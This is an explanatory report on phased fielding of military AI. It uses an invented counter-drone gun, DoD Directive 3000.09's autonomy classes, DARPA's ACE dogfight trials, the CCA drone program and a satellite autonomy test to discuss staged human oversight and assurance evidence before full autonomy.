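# Phased fielding of military AI: stages, evidence and operator trust before full autonomy

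## What phased fielding means, and the terms it uses

Phased fielding means bringing a military system into use in steps. Each step expands what the system may do, under what conditions it may do it, or how many units have it, and someone reviews the evidence from each step before allowing the next. It matters most for systems whose software can select targets or steer vehicles by itself, since a commander can give such a system some or all of that work.

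An invented example helps explain most of the terms. An air base has a gun that shoots down small attack drones. The gun has a radar, a camera and software trained on recorded images to tell drones from birds and friendly aircraft. The base commander would eventually like the gun to cope with a night attack by more drones than any gunner could handle. If the gun reaches that point, it will do so in five stages.

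In *shadow operation* the gunner works the gun by hand. The software runs on the same live radar and camera feed and logs what it would have fired at, and when. Its output doesn't reach the gunner's screen or the trigger, so its mistakes don't affect what the gun fires at. Analysts later compare the log with what the gunner did and count the drones both caught, the drones only one of them caught, and the birds the software would have shot at.

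In the next stage, *advice*, the software draws a box around each suspected drone on the gunner's screen and ranks the boxes by urgency, but the gunner still aims and fires. A software error can now do harm, but only if the gunner believes it.

Under *firing on consent*, the software also aims, but the gun fires only when the gunner presses a button for that particular target. Under *firing unless vetoed*, the software selects a target, starts a countdown of a few seconds and fires unless the gunner stops it. If the gunner looks away and misses the countdown, the gun fires, whereas under firing on consent it would not. In the last stage, *firing alone*, someone switches the gun on and leaves, and the gun selects and engages targets with nobody watching.

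Each of these is a stage, meaning a period in which a set number of systems may do set tasks, under set conditions and with set human supervision. Changing any of these changes the stage, though people tend to think only about the supervision. For example, the commander might allow one gun to fire on consent, by day, in clear weather, over the empty scrub north of the runway. Adding rain, a second gun or the approach over the village would change the stage, just as removing the consent button would. The gun's operating conditions are the places, weather, targets, enemy measures and communications for which she has approved it.

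A gate is the decision between two stages, and it has four possible outcomes: advance, stay, restrict or withdraw. If advancing is the only outcome anyone will consider, the program is following a timetable and has no gate. Suppose that in a month of firing on consent, the software submits 900 targets for the gunner's approval. The gunner rejects 40, of which 31 turn out to be herons at dusk. The commander could keep the gun at its current stage and collect another month of data. She could restrict it to full daylight, or withdraw the software until its developers have fixed the error. She could also advance if she considers shooting 31 herons a month acceptable, though she would then want to know what else the software might mistake for a target at dusk.

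### How the Pentagon classifies these weapons

The United States classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines the categories. This report uses the January 2023 wording, but in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for the directive to be updated within 90 days.

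A *semi-autonomous* weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A system that gave operators a veto but too little time to use it would presumably not meet this definition.

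The five stages of the gun fit these classes as follows.

| Stage | What the software does | If the gunner does nothing | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Logs what it would have fired at | No shot | None: the output has no effect |
| Advice | Marks and ranks suspected drones | No shot | Semi-autonomous |
| Firing on consent | Aims, then waits for the button | No shot | Semi-autonomous |
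| Firing unless vetoed | Selects, counts down, fires | The gun fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Firing alone | Selects and fires | There is no gunner | Autonomous, with no supervision |

A single class can cover more than one stage. A system that moves from giving advice to firing with an operator's consent takes over the aiming but stays in the same class. The word "autonomous" also covers both systems that fire unless an operator vetoes it and systems that fire alone, so this report uses *full autonomy* only for a system that, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human action and no supervising operator.

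Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense uses it to mean a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class or a particular model. A gunner who approves "those six drones coming in over the fence" and lets the gun choose the order is therefore still using a semi-autonomous weapon, but one who approves "any quadcopter of that make" is not. The distinction is less clear once targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a hypothetical in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them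 one by one, and the same difficulty would arise if six drones split up over an air base.

The directive requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this standard is vague on purpose because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and its policy and definitions do not use the phrase "human in the loop".

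Even specialists get this wrong. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary on the directive's first version from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen quotes an army colonel who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office. Allen writes that the colonel is "simply wrong" to believe that policy requires him to keep a human in the decision to fire.

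Officials and military doctrine still use the phrase. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official telling reporters that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The report also says that targeting doctrine revised that April describes human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and, as a later development, systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The official was describing how the department says it operates now, and the directive does not make that arrangement permanent.

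According to Just Security, academic writers use "in the loop" for roughly what the directive calls semi-autonomous and "on the loop" for something close to operator-supervised. The same machine can fit either label, depending on how people use it. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as "on the loop" weapons that can run a whole mission while a person supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. If so, users are running a weapon capable of operator-supervised autonomy as a semi-autonomous one. Phased fielding depends on that possibility, because it allows the gun to pass through all five stages without changes to its hardware.

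The classes can also apply to software outside the gun. CSIS's mid-2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* points out that the test is functional, so software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones from a command post can meet it just as a munition can. The paper recommends that the directive cover such software explicitly. Because the classes can cover such software, each stage of phased fielding has to describe the whole arrangement of weapon, software and operator. If a command-post program chose the gun's targets and the gunner merely confirmed them, a stage that described only the gun would omit the most important part, the program's choice of targets.

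### Two kinds of testing, and software that changes

Before a weapon reaches troops, it normally goes through test and evaluation, which means gathering evidence about how the system behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria.

In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its design requirements and how it fails when it doesn't. For the gun, they fly drones along known paths at a test range and count hits, misses and false alarms.

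Operational testing checks whether the troops who will use a system can do their job with it, in conditions as close to war as testers can arrange and against a clever mock enemy. For a gun that shoots down drones, the crew would be tired, the radio link would be poor, and the drones would fly in low from behind the fuel store.

The Department of Defense assigns oversight of development testing and operational testing to separate offices, and this split seems likely to survive the current reorganisation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan, announced in September 2026, to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. Under the plan, one body would handle development testing of autonomous systems, and a separate task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment.

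For an artillery shell, passing both kinds of test can justify a single approval that lasts for years, because a shell made next year will behave like the one tested on the range. Such an approval is harder to justify for learned software. Developers produce this software by running a learning algorithm over training data, so the gun's behavior depends on which drones, birds and skies were in the recordings. No one can tell from the code how it will respond to a drone unlike any of those. Conditions also change, as when winter comes or the enemy paints its drones white and flies them among gulls. Developers respond by retraining the software on new data, and the result is, in an important sense, a different product from the one the testers passed.

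That creates a dilemma, which CSIS described in 2022. If a weapon must go through the full approval process after every retraining, the process could become impossible to complete, and troops would be left with a model that gets worse as the war goes on. If retraining needs no fresh approval, the original approval soon applies to software that nobody is using. Allen proposed approving the method of updating: how developers gather new data, how they test each new version, and which new features would trigger a full review. He compared this to the way regulators treat software updates in cars. The directive's 2023 text goes partway toward this by requiring monitoring for changes that call for more testing. A stage applies a similar idea on a smaller scale, because it permits the use of a particular version in particular conditions, and that permission must be reconsidered when either changes.

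All this applies to learned software, not to every autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been around for decades, needs no machine learning to circle for up to nine hours, wait for a radar signal that matches its stored library, and dive on the source with no human decision in between. A single approval suits a weapon like that better than it suits learned software, although even the Harpy's library must go out of date.

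### What phased fielding is not

A prototype helps a team learn whether something can be built and what it should look like, and the team can throw it away afterwards. In phased fielding, the system is already good enough to use, and the question is how much it should be allowed to do. The two overlap because armed forces send prototypes to war. The Department of Defense therefore includes prototypes in its definition of fielding, which is placing a weapon in operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Project Agincourt will follow a new prototyping model, "warfighting acquisition", which brings operators together with entrepreneurs and moves money and decisions closer to frontline units. That could improve a weapon very quickly, but it would be phased fielding only if evidence also determined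 how much authority the weapon received.

Buying weapons in batches is not necessarily phased fielding. A ministry that orders 50 guns, then 200, then 1,000 limits its losses if the manufacturer performs badly. But if all 50 may fire without human approval from the first day, the ministry has not phased in autonomous firing, which could kill the wrong people. A larger order counts as a new stage when the decision to place it depends on how the earlier guns performed. CSIS calls buying drones "the easy part" and complains that the software and experience needed to run them lag behind.

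The Pentagon accepts some of this in its own counter-drone work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Under the memo, delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. Hegseth also tells officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk. An approval with conditions and an end date is close to a stage, but under the memo operators use the system while officials finish the longer-term documentation. A gate would also require evidence from that use before anyone expanded it.

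The third confusion is between phased fielding and a permanent rule that a human must decide. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" want such a rule, and the United Nations' New Agenda for Peace set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, which Just Security judged unmet. Some officers also favor a version of the rule. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, wanted a human to decide on lethal effects against another human, and thought, wrongly by CSIS's account, that existing policy already required this. Even ten thousand engagements without error would not persuade someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill. Phased fielding leaves the last step open to evidence. The gun may reach firing alone, or it may stay at firing on consent for its whole service life because nobody produced good enough grounds for more.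 The two ideas can also be combined, with a legal ceiling on authority and gates at every step below it.

### Two aims

Phasing is slower than switching everything on at once, so it has to buy something. Its supporters hope for two things.

One aim of phased fielding is *calibrated trust*, which means the gunner relies on the software where it is reliable and doubts it where it isn't. A gunner who has rejected 31 herons that the software marked as targets knows to check its targets carefully at dusk. A gunner who first uses the gun on the night of the attack has only the manufacturer's claims, and may believe all of them or none.

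The other is to find failures while they do little harm. A flaw that makes the system record a heron as a target in the shadow log could make it shoot down a returning helicopter once it is firing alone. The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between person and machine, as well as jamming, decoys and coding mistakes. The department adds that minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target, which is right, because a gun that lets the drones through has also failed. CSIS is impatient with "indefinite caution" but still wants the force to learn how a system behaves and where it fails "as autonomy is progressively expanded".

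Both aims depend on someone monitoring and keeping records, which may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, questioned ten officials about ten of the more than 300 military AI projects under way. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, and the answers may improve because some of the projects were at an early stage. If they don't, the people deciding at the next gate will have little evidence beyond the initial tests.

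## What separates one stage from the next

Each stage of the air-base gun limits five things: the part of the gunner's work that people delegate to the software, the operating conditions, how serious and irreversible the harm from an error can be, the number of units, and the time and area of use.

### The five limits

The *function* is the work to be done. Shooting down a drone involves noticing it, deciding that it is hostile, aiming, choosing when to fire, and firing. The commander can delegate some of these tasks and keep the rest.

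The *operating conditions* include the enemy, who changes them on purpose. If the gun has only faced drones from the base's own stores, its tests have left out an opponent trying to make it fail, even if the weather and terrain closely matched those in the field.

The *harm* an error does depends on what the software controls. Suppose the commander replaces the gun with a jammer that cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The software may still mistake a friendly drone for a hostile one, but the crew can switch the jammer off and the drone will probably recover, whereas nobody can call back a shell. The commander could reasonably let the software run the jammer alone long before she lets it run the gun alone, even though it makes the same decisions in both jobs.

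Errors increase with the *number* of guns fielded. In the month when it fired only with a gunner's consent, the gun submitted 31 herons as targets, so fifty guns on similar airfields would submit about 1,550. If the guns instead fired unless a gunner vetoed the shot, and gunners missed one countdown in ten, one gun would shoot about three herons a month and fifty would shoot about 155. Many guns could also make the same error at once, because all fifty run the same software and might all misread a new type of friendly aircraft on the same night.

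*Time and area* matter even for one gun with one gunner. Permission to use the gun for an hour during a raid is narrower than permission to use it continuously for a month, when it is more likely to encounter something unusual. A wider area puts more objects in view that might resemble a target, such as a delivery drone.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out such limits for a flight test of a neural network that flies a wingman beside a lead aircraft. The pilots fly only in weather clear enough to navigate by eye, within a set altitude band and in a formation of two. The test starts after the pilot enters the test range and stops before the pilot leaves it. To limit harm, the aircraft carries a run-time monitor that guards against collisions and a safety pilot who is ready to take over. The pilots enforce the limits by taking control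 and ending the test if anything falls outside the expected conditions.

### Why one "level of autonomy" misleads

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of civil AI agents (software that operates tools, computers or robots), Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that the common practice of using a single level of autonomy, which rises as humans do less, hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. They separate the authority people delegate to a system, how long its goals and permissions persist, and how directly its actions affect the world. On their account, a narrow coding program whose work people can check with tests may be easier to verify than a stronger model clicking through someone's account.

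The US Air Force tests AI pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16. It is also buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly beside its crewed fighters. It wants at least 500 of them by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

| Limit | X-62A, dogfight trials of 2023 | CCA, as the Air Force plans to use them |
|---|---|---|
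| Function | Software flies the whole dogfight | Software flies the aircraft; a person decides on weapon release |
| Operating conditions | Test flights under combat training rules | Airspace that an enemy contests |
| Harm from an error | Collision, with pilots aboard who can disengage the software | Collision, or a missile that nobody can take back |
| Number of units | One | At least 500 |
| Time and area | Single test flights near one base | Wherever crewed fighters go to war |

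A scale that measures only how little people do ranks the X-62A above the CCA, even though the CCA fleet clearly needs more evidence behind it. The X-62A's software chose every maneuver in the fight, while the CCA's software has to wait for a human before releasing a weapon. A single level is therefore a poor guide to how large the next step is. It is still useful in law and policy, where who selects the target matters most, and the Pentagon bases its classes on that distinction.

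### One change at a time

Separate limits also make failures easier to explain, if people change them one at a time. Suppose the commander lets the gun fire unless the gunner vetoes it, and in the same week approves it for rain and adds a second gun. One of the guns then fires at a friendly helicopter. Rain on the lens may have confused the software, the two radars may have interfered with each other, or the gunner may have missed the countdown. Any of these causes may also have combined, so the three changes leave seven possible explanations. Each further change roughly doubles that number. If the commander had changed only the weather limit, investigators would start with the rain, though they would still have to consider a fault that predated the change.

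Widening one limit at a time takes longer, and it can miss failures that appear only when two conditions meet, such as rain and a second radar. If a program never tests those conditions together, the failure will first appear in combat. Engineers can try thousands of combinations in simulation, where losing a helicopter costs nothing. It therefore makes sense to vary everything at once in simulation and to widen one limit at a time once errors can hurt people.

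### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program called Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in air combat. It started with dogfights, which are fights between aircraft within sight of each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper from one of the competing teams, explains that ACE began there because human pilots have to master dogfighting maneuvers before they go on to escort missions or attacks on air defenses.

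The first public result came in August 2020, in a three-day final flown in simulated F-16s. An AI agent (the program that flies the aircraft) from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the agents of seven other companies and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The software had full control of the fight from the start, but the simulation was easier than real combat. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a real turn. Each aircraft did damage by holding a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long on its opponent, instead of firing a gun.

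Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulation also failed to teach the agents something every pilot knows, which is to avoid breaking the airplane by overloading its structure. The team added structural limits before any agent flew a real jet.

ACE had planned to fly the agents next on aircraft smaller than a fighter, but went straight to the X-62A instead. This saved a year or more, according to the program manager quoted in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The smaller aircraft would mainly have limited the harm of a crash, and the X-62A limited harm in another way. It has two seats, and the safety pilots can disengage the AI independently of the AI's own software. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in Prince's *The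 AI Test Force* that the school could use the X-62A to test very immature software without really putting the aircraft or crew at risk.

The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights, shared between ACE and a laboratory program on combat beyond visual range. The aircraft was now real, but the opponents and weapons were still simulated. The agents, which came from four organizations, had to stay inside real airspace boundaries. ACE's manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he had expected. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and the laboratory's team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours. They could compare agents cleanly because only the software changed, not the aircraft.

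By September 2023 the program had flown 21 test flights and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). That averages nearly 5,000 lines a flight, so the software that met a human opponent in September differed a great deal from the software that first flew the previous December. The early flights therefore gave better evidence about the test method and the aircraft's safeguards than about the final agents.

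That September the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first fights between an AI and a human in real aircraft. The new risk was that the software could hit another airplane with a person inside. The team increased that risk in small steps, having the X-62A fly defensively, then attack, and only then meet the F-16 nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined closing speed. At that speed, it takes a little over a second to cover 2,000 feet.

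The team tested whether the agents stayed within the aircraft's flight limits and clear of the ground and other aircraft. It also tested whether they obeyed combat training rules, respected the zones in which they could use weapons, and had a clear line of fire. Human pilots follow these rules in training, so an agent that won by breaking them would have failed.

The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, which is good evidence that the program could run such fights safely with those precautions. It is much weaker evidence of how often the software would fail without them, and the published accounts don't give the number of engagements. The accounts also differ on whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. DefenseScoop's dates suggest that they do, while Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights.

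In April 2024 the program manager declined to say who won in the X-62A tests because the outcome was classified. The previous December Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said of DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed combat that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". His qualification matters because the AI may not do as well under other conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A tests didn't cover: real-world sensors, contested environments, adversaries that don't cooperate, and missions other than air-to-air combat.

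Testers have since widened some of these limits. In September 2024 the X-62A flew 14 test points with a run-time monitor while a human pilot deliberately pushed against its limits, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). A later headline on TWZ, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft carried an infrared search pod and intercepted a T-38 jet playing the enemy. The headline appears beside Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). If the headline is accurate, the software has moved some way from perfect information toward a real sensor.

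### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Kendall said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with the CCA program. ACE showed that learned software could fly a fighter through violent maneuvers with safety pilots aboard. Having those pilots made it reasonable for ACE to skip a step, but a CCA has no cockpit and so lacks that precaution.

The Air Force chose two designs for the first batch, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. (The Y marks a prototype.) Testing began with basic flying, with the YFQ-42A taking off in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force details first test flight of YFQ-42A*, the first flight supplied data on airworthiness, flight autonomy and the integration of mission systems. Mission software came next, and in February 2026 the Air Force said that it had integrated autonomy software into both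 prototypes. It did so through a government-owned architecture, which lets the Air Force move software between aircraft and suppliers.

Engineers added weapons in smaller steps. Early in 2026 the aircraft carried inert missiles without releasing them, so engineers could check how the added load affected handling. They then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, using simulation to see whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* calls this "a deliberate, phased test progression", and the sequence follows the rule of changing one thing at a time. If a later launch upset the aircraft, engineers would already know that it could carry the missile safely.

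The first launch came in July, when a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) quotes the Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, as saying the missile "was tracking the target". Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target digital. The shot therefore tested the chain from operator to aircraft to missile, but it couldn't show whether a CCA would find a real enemy aircraft that was trying to hide. The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay.

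In its account of the July shot, the Air Force says that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same statement, General Dale White, who manages major weapons programs, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These claims are consistent if a person picks the target and orders the shot while the aircraft handles the steps in between, much like the gun when it fires on consent. A pilot who sets a narrow parameter, such as "that aircraft, now", still chooses the target, but a wide one, such as "anything hostile in this box for ten minutes", would leave much of that choice to the software. It is unclear from the published description how specific the pilot has to be.

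The program also lost an aircraft on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff, injuring nobody. General Atomics paused flight testing but continued work on the ground. According to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, the company's review traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new design for the prototype. YFQ-42A flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes.

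This is a fairly good example of what prototypes are for. The company lost a machine, found the fault and changed the software while nobody's life depended on the result. A combat aircraft can also fail for reasons unrelated to choosing targets. If the Air Force had judged its progress only by how much it let the software decide about weapons, it would have overlooked this kind of failure.

#### Production and the evidence

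On 17 June 2026, ten weeks after the crash, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs, four months ahead of schedule. By then the aircraft had been flying for months and engineers had integrated autonomy software, but neither aircraft had launched a missile. General Atomics had started production even earlier. Defense Daily's *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap* reports that in April the company described the crashed aircraft as one of several already in low-rate initial production.

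The Air Force expects to choose the mission software later still, about a year after ordering the aircraft. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that six companies share a pool for software contracts, and that three of them start in the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force expects to name a main supplier by summer 2027. Evidence about engines and handling should still apply whichever product wins, but evidence about how an aircraft behaves on a mission may not, because that behavior depends on the software version.

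The Air Force can answer that a production order limits how many aircraft exist but doesn't authorize them to fight, and that later decisions will limit what they may do. Testing also requires aircraft, which take time to build. AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports that Anduril's contract includes an initial group for testing, validation and "eventual operational fielding". The software contracts also contain something like a gate, since the Air Force will pay a supplier's full license fee only if the product provides a combat capability that meets the users' needs.

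That answer works only if the later decisions stay open. In June the Air Force spoke of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and by September it wanted at least 500 by 2032. Trevithick calls this a step up from recent plans, though the two targets have different deadlines. Between the two statements, the program fired one inert missile at a digital target. A service will find it harder to keep hundreds of aircraft on order at a restricted stage than a dozen prototypes.

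Trials have also begun to cover everyday operations. Rogoway describes work on how pilots will control the drones from the cockpit and how maintainers will handle them on the ground, including deployment trials at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. An F-22 pilot has already controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit. This tests a limit that missile tests do not, because the person supervising the drone must also fly a fighter. Both designs were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026 alongside the Air Force's existing aircraft, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

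### A satellite that chooses where to point

A small satellite is a clearer example, partly because its engineers have published their findings from each step. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem weapons testers also face. Owners won't trust an AI controller that has had little testing, and they won't lend a satellite to test one they don't trust.

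The controller was a neural network that had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. When the Sun drifted toward the chosen direction, the two demands conflicted, and the network had to turn the sensor away. The network's function stayed the same from the first simulation through to orbit, while the engineers replaced the simulated world around it piece by piece.

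The developers first ran thousands of tests of the satellite controller in a simulation built on textbook physics, searching for combinations that would make it fail. They then moved to a more detailed simulation of the satellite. For the next ten tests, they ran the software on the satellite's type of processor, connected to a simulated spacecraft. Eight more tests added a duplicate of the circuit board that controls the satellite's orientation before the controller went into orbit.

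The ten processor tests exposed two faults. The software sent commands too often, so the satellite had no time to settle between turns, and it made an error in calculating those commands. Both faults would have been awkward to discover in orbit, where there are few opportunities to test. Because the spacecraft was still simulated in these tests, the engineers had fewer possible causes to check.

It was important that the software's decisions affected what happened next in every test. Spacecraft testers often feed recorded data to a program and check that it responds on time, but this can't show what happens when a poor turn leaves the satellite in a worse position for the next decision. Shadow operation of the air-base gun has the same limitation, because the drones in the log react to what the gunner did, not to what the software would have done.

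Like ACE, the satellite team skipped a step. The team's framework includes tests in which robot arms or low-friction platforms imitate a spacecraft's motion, mainly to expose cameras and other sensors to real-world noise. The team left those tests out because the controller did no sensing of its own. That is a sounder reason than saving time, because it explains why this system didn't need what the step tests. The team would presumably have to restore the step for a satellite that steered by camera.

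In orbit, the controller kept the Sun outside the forbidden zone as required. About 1,250 seconds into the test, it stopped meeting the pointing requirement because it was turning away from the Sun. Whether the test succeeded depends on which limit matters more to the owner. The controller's error was reversible, because a sensor pointed the wrong way for a few minutes can be turned back, whereas a blinded sensor may never recover.

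Hobbs and colleagues found that their ground tests closely matched the flight and conclude that such tests can predict behavior in orbit. The evidence is slightly weaker than that because they produced the published comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand. The match shows that the simulations represented the satellite well. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that, before launch, such tests can only give trends and a range of expected behavior.

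Future satellites may retrain their own neural networks in orbit. Until now, engineers have trained the networks on the ground and had time to test each version before sending it up. A network that learned in orbit could change its behavior after the last ground test, moving the satellite to a new stage without anyone deciding that it should.

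## What evidence a gate should require

Before opening a gate, the commander needs both good test results from the current stage and a reason to think they will carry over to the next, where the gun will do something it hasn't done before. Engineers set out that reasoning in an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim about the system in use, the evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two.

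### An assurance case for one step

One example is the step from firing only with the gunner's consent to firing unless the gunner vetoes the shot. Suppose the developers have retrained the software to recognize herons, and the gun has spent another month firing only with consent. Before that month began, the commander decided to tolerate at most two wrong shots a month at the next stage. A shot is wrong if the gunner would have rejected the target given time to look.

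The claim is that one gun running version 5 of the software, by day, in clear weather and over the scrub north of the runway, can fire unless vetoed and take no more than two wrong shots a month. It rests on three sub-claims, each with its own evidence:

- The software seldom selects a wrong target. Over the month it submitted 880 targets, and the gunner rejected ten.
- The gunner catches most wrong selections in time. In drills, testers planted 100 false targets, and the gunner vetoed 90 before the countdown ended.
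- A veto always stops the shot. Technicians pressed the button 300 times at random moments in the countdown, sometimes with the radio link cut, and the gun held its fire every time.

The argument is that next month will resemble last month, because the gun will run the same software in the same airspace. The software will make about ten wrong selections and the gunner will fail to catch one in ten, so the gun will fire about one wrong shot, which is half the limit.

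This calculation follows a general pattern. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, writes the expected loss from failures as

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F, H]

where F is a failure, H is harm that gets past the safeguards, and S is how bad the harm is. Each factor needs its own evidence. The month's log shows how often the software fails, and the drills and button tests show how often a failure would get past the gunner. The commander still has to judge severity, because shooting a heron is not as bad as shooting a surveyor's drone. Srivastava also counts harm that involves no failure at all. If the gun correctly shoots down a hostile drone and the wreckage lands on the village road, nothing in the commander's claim covers it.

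This case fails even if all its evidence is accurate, because multiplying ten by one in ten gives the right answer only if the software's mistakes are unrelated to the gunner's lapses. The testers planted their false targets one at a time. But in the month's log, eight of the ten wrong selections came on two afternoons when flocks crossed the scrub, with up to four targets in view at once. At the next stage, up to four countdowns would run at the same time, and if the gunner missed half of those eight wrong selections, the gun would take about four wrong shots a month, twice the limit. The month on consent couldn't have exposed this problem, because a gunner who falls behind on consent merely fires late.

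The commander could order new drills with overlapping countdowns, or she could narrow the claim so that the gun fires unless vetoed only while it tracks a single target, and goes back to waiting for consent when a second one appears. Limiting the gun to two hours a day would be a poor substitute. Under Srivastava's rules, where a serious harm is possible, a restriction has to block the route by which the harm arises, and a cap on use only makes the harm rarer. The narrower claim has good support, but it doesn't cover the mass night attack for which she wanted the gun, so that use will need separate evidence.

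### Evidence at each gate

The table applies six kinds of evidence to the gun's four gates. These kinds of evidence roughly follow the checks the Department of Defense requires before it fields a new autonomous weapon.

| Evidence | Shadow operation to advice | Advice to firing on consent | Firing on consent to firing unless vetoed | Firing unless vetoed to firing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | The log includes nearly every drone the gunner caught | The aim stays on target in range firings | Wrong selections stay under a preset limit | Wrong selections stay under a limit that assumes nobody will catch them |
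| Conditions covered | The light and weather in which the gunner will use it | The same, with recoil shaking the camera | The same, with several targets at once | Anything likely to happen before someone returns |
| Enemy interference | Painted drones, and drones flying among gulls | Decoys that draw the crew's fire | Attempts to provoke wrong shots and swamp the gunner | Days of attempts by a mock enemy that learns from each one |
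| Operator performance | The gunner does no worse with the boxes than without | The gunner rejects planted errors | A tired gunner vetoes planted errors in a mock raid | Whoever switches the gun on sets the right area and time |
| Legal review | Covers advice on targets | Covers aiming by software | Covers selection by software | Covers selection with nobody supervising |
| Ability to stop | The gunner can hide the boxes | The gun never fires without consent, even after a fault | A veto works at any moment in the countdown | The gun shuts down on a timer, outside its area, and on a remote signal |
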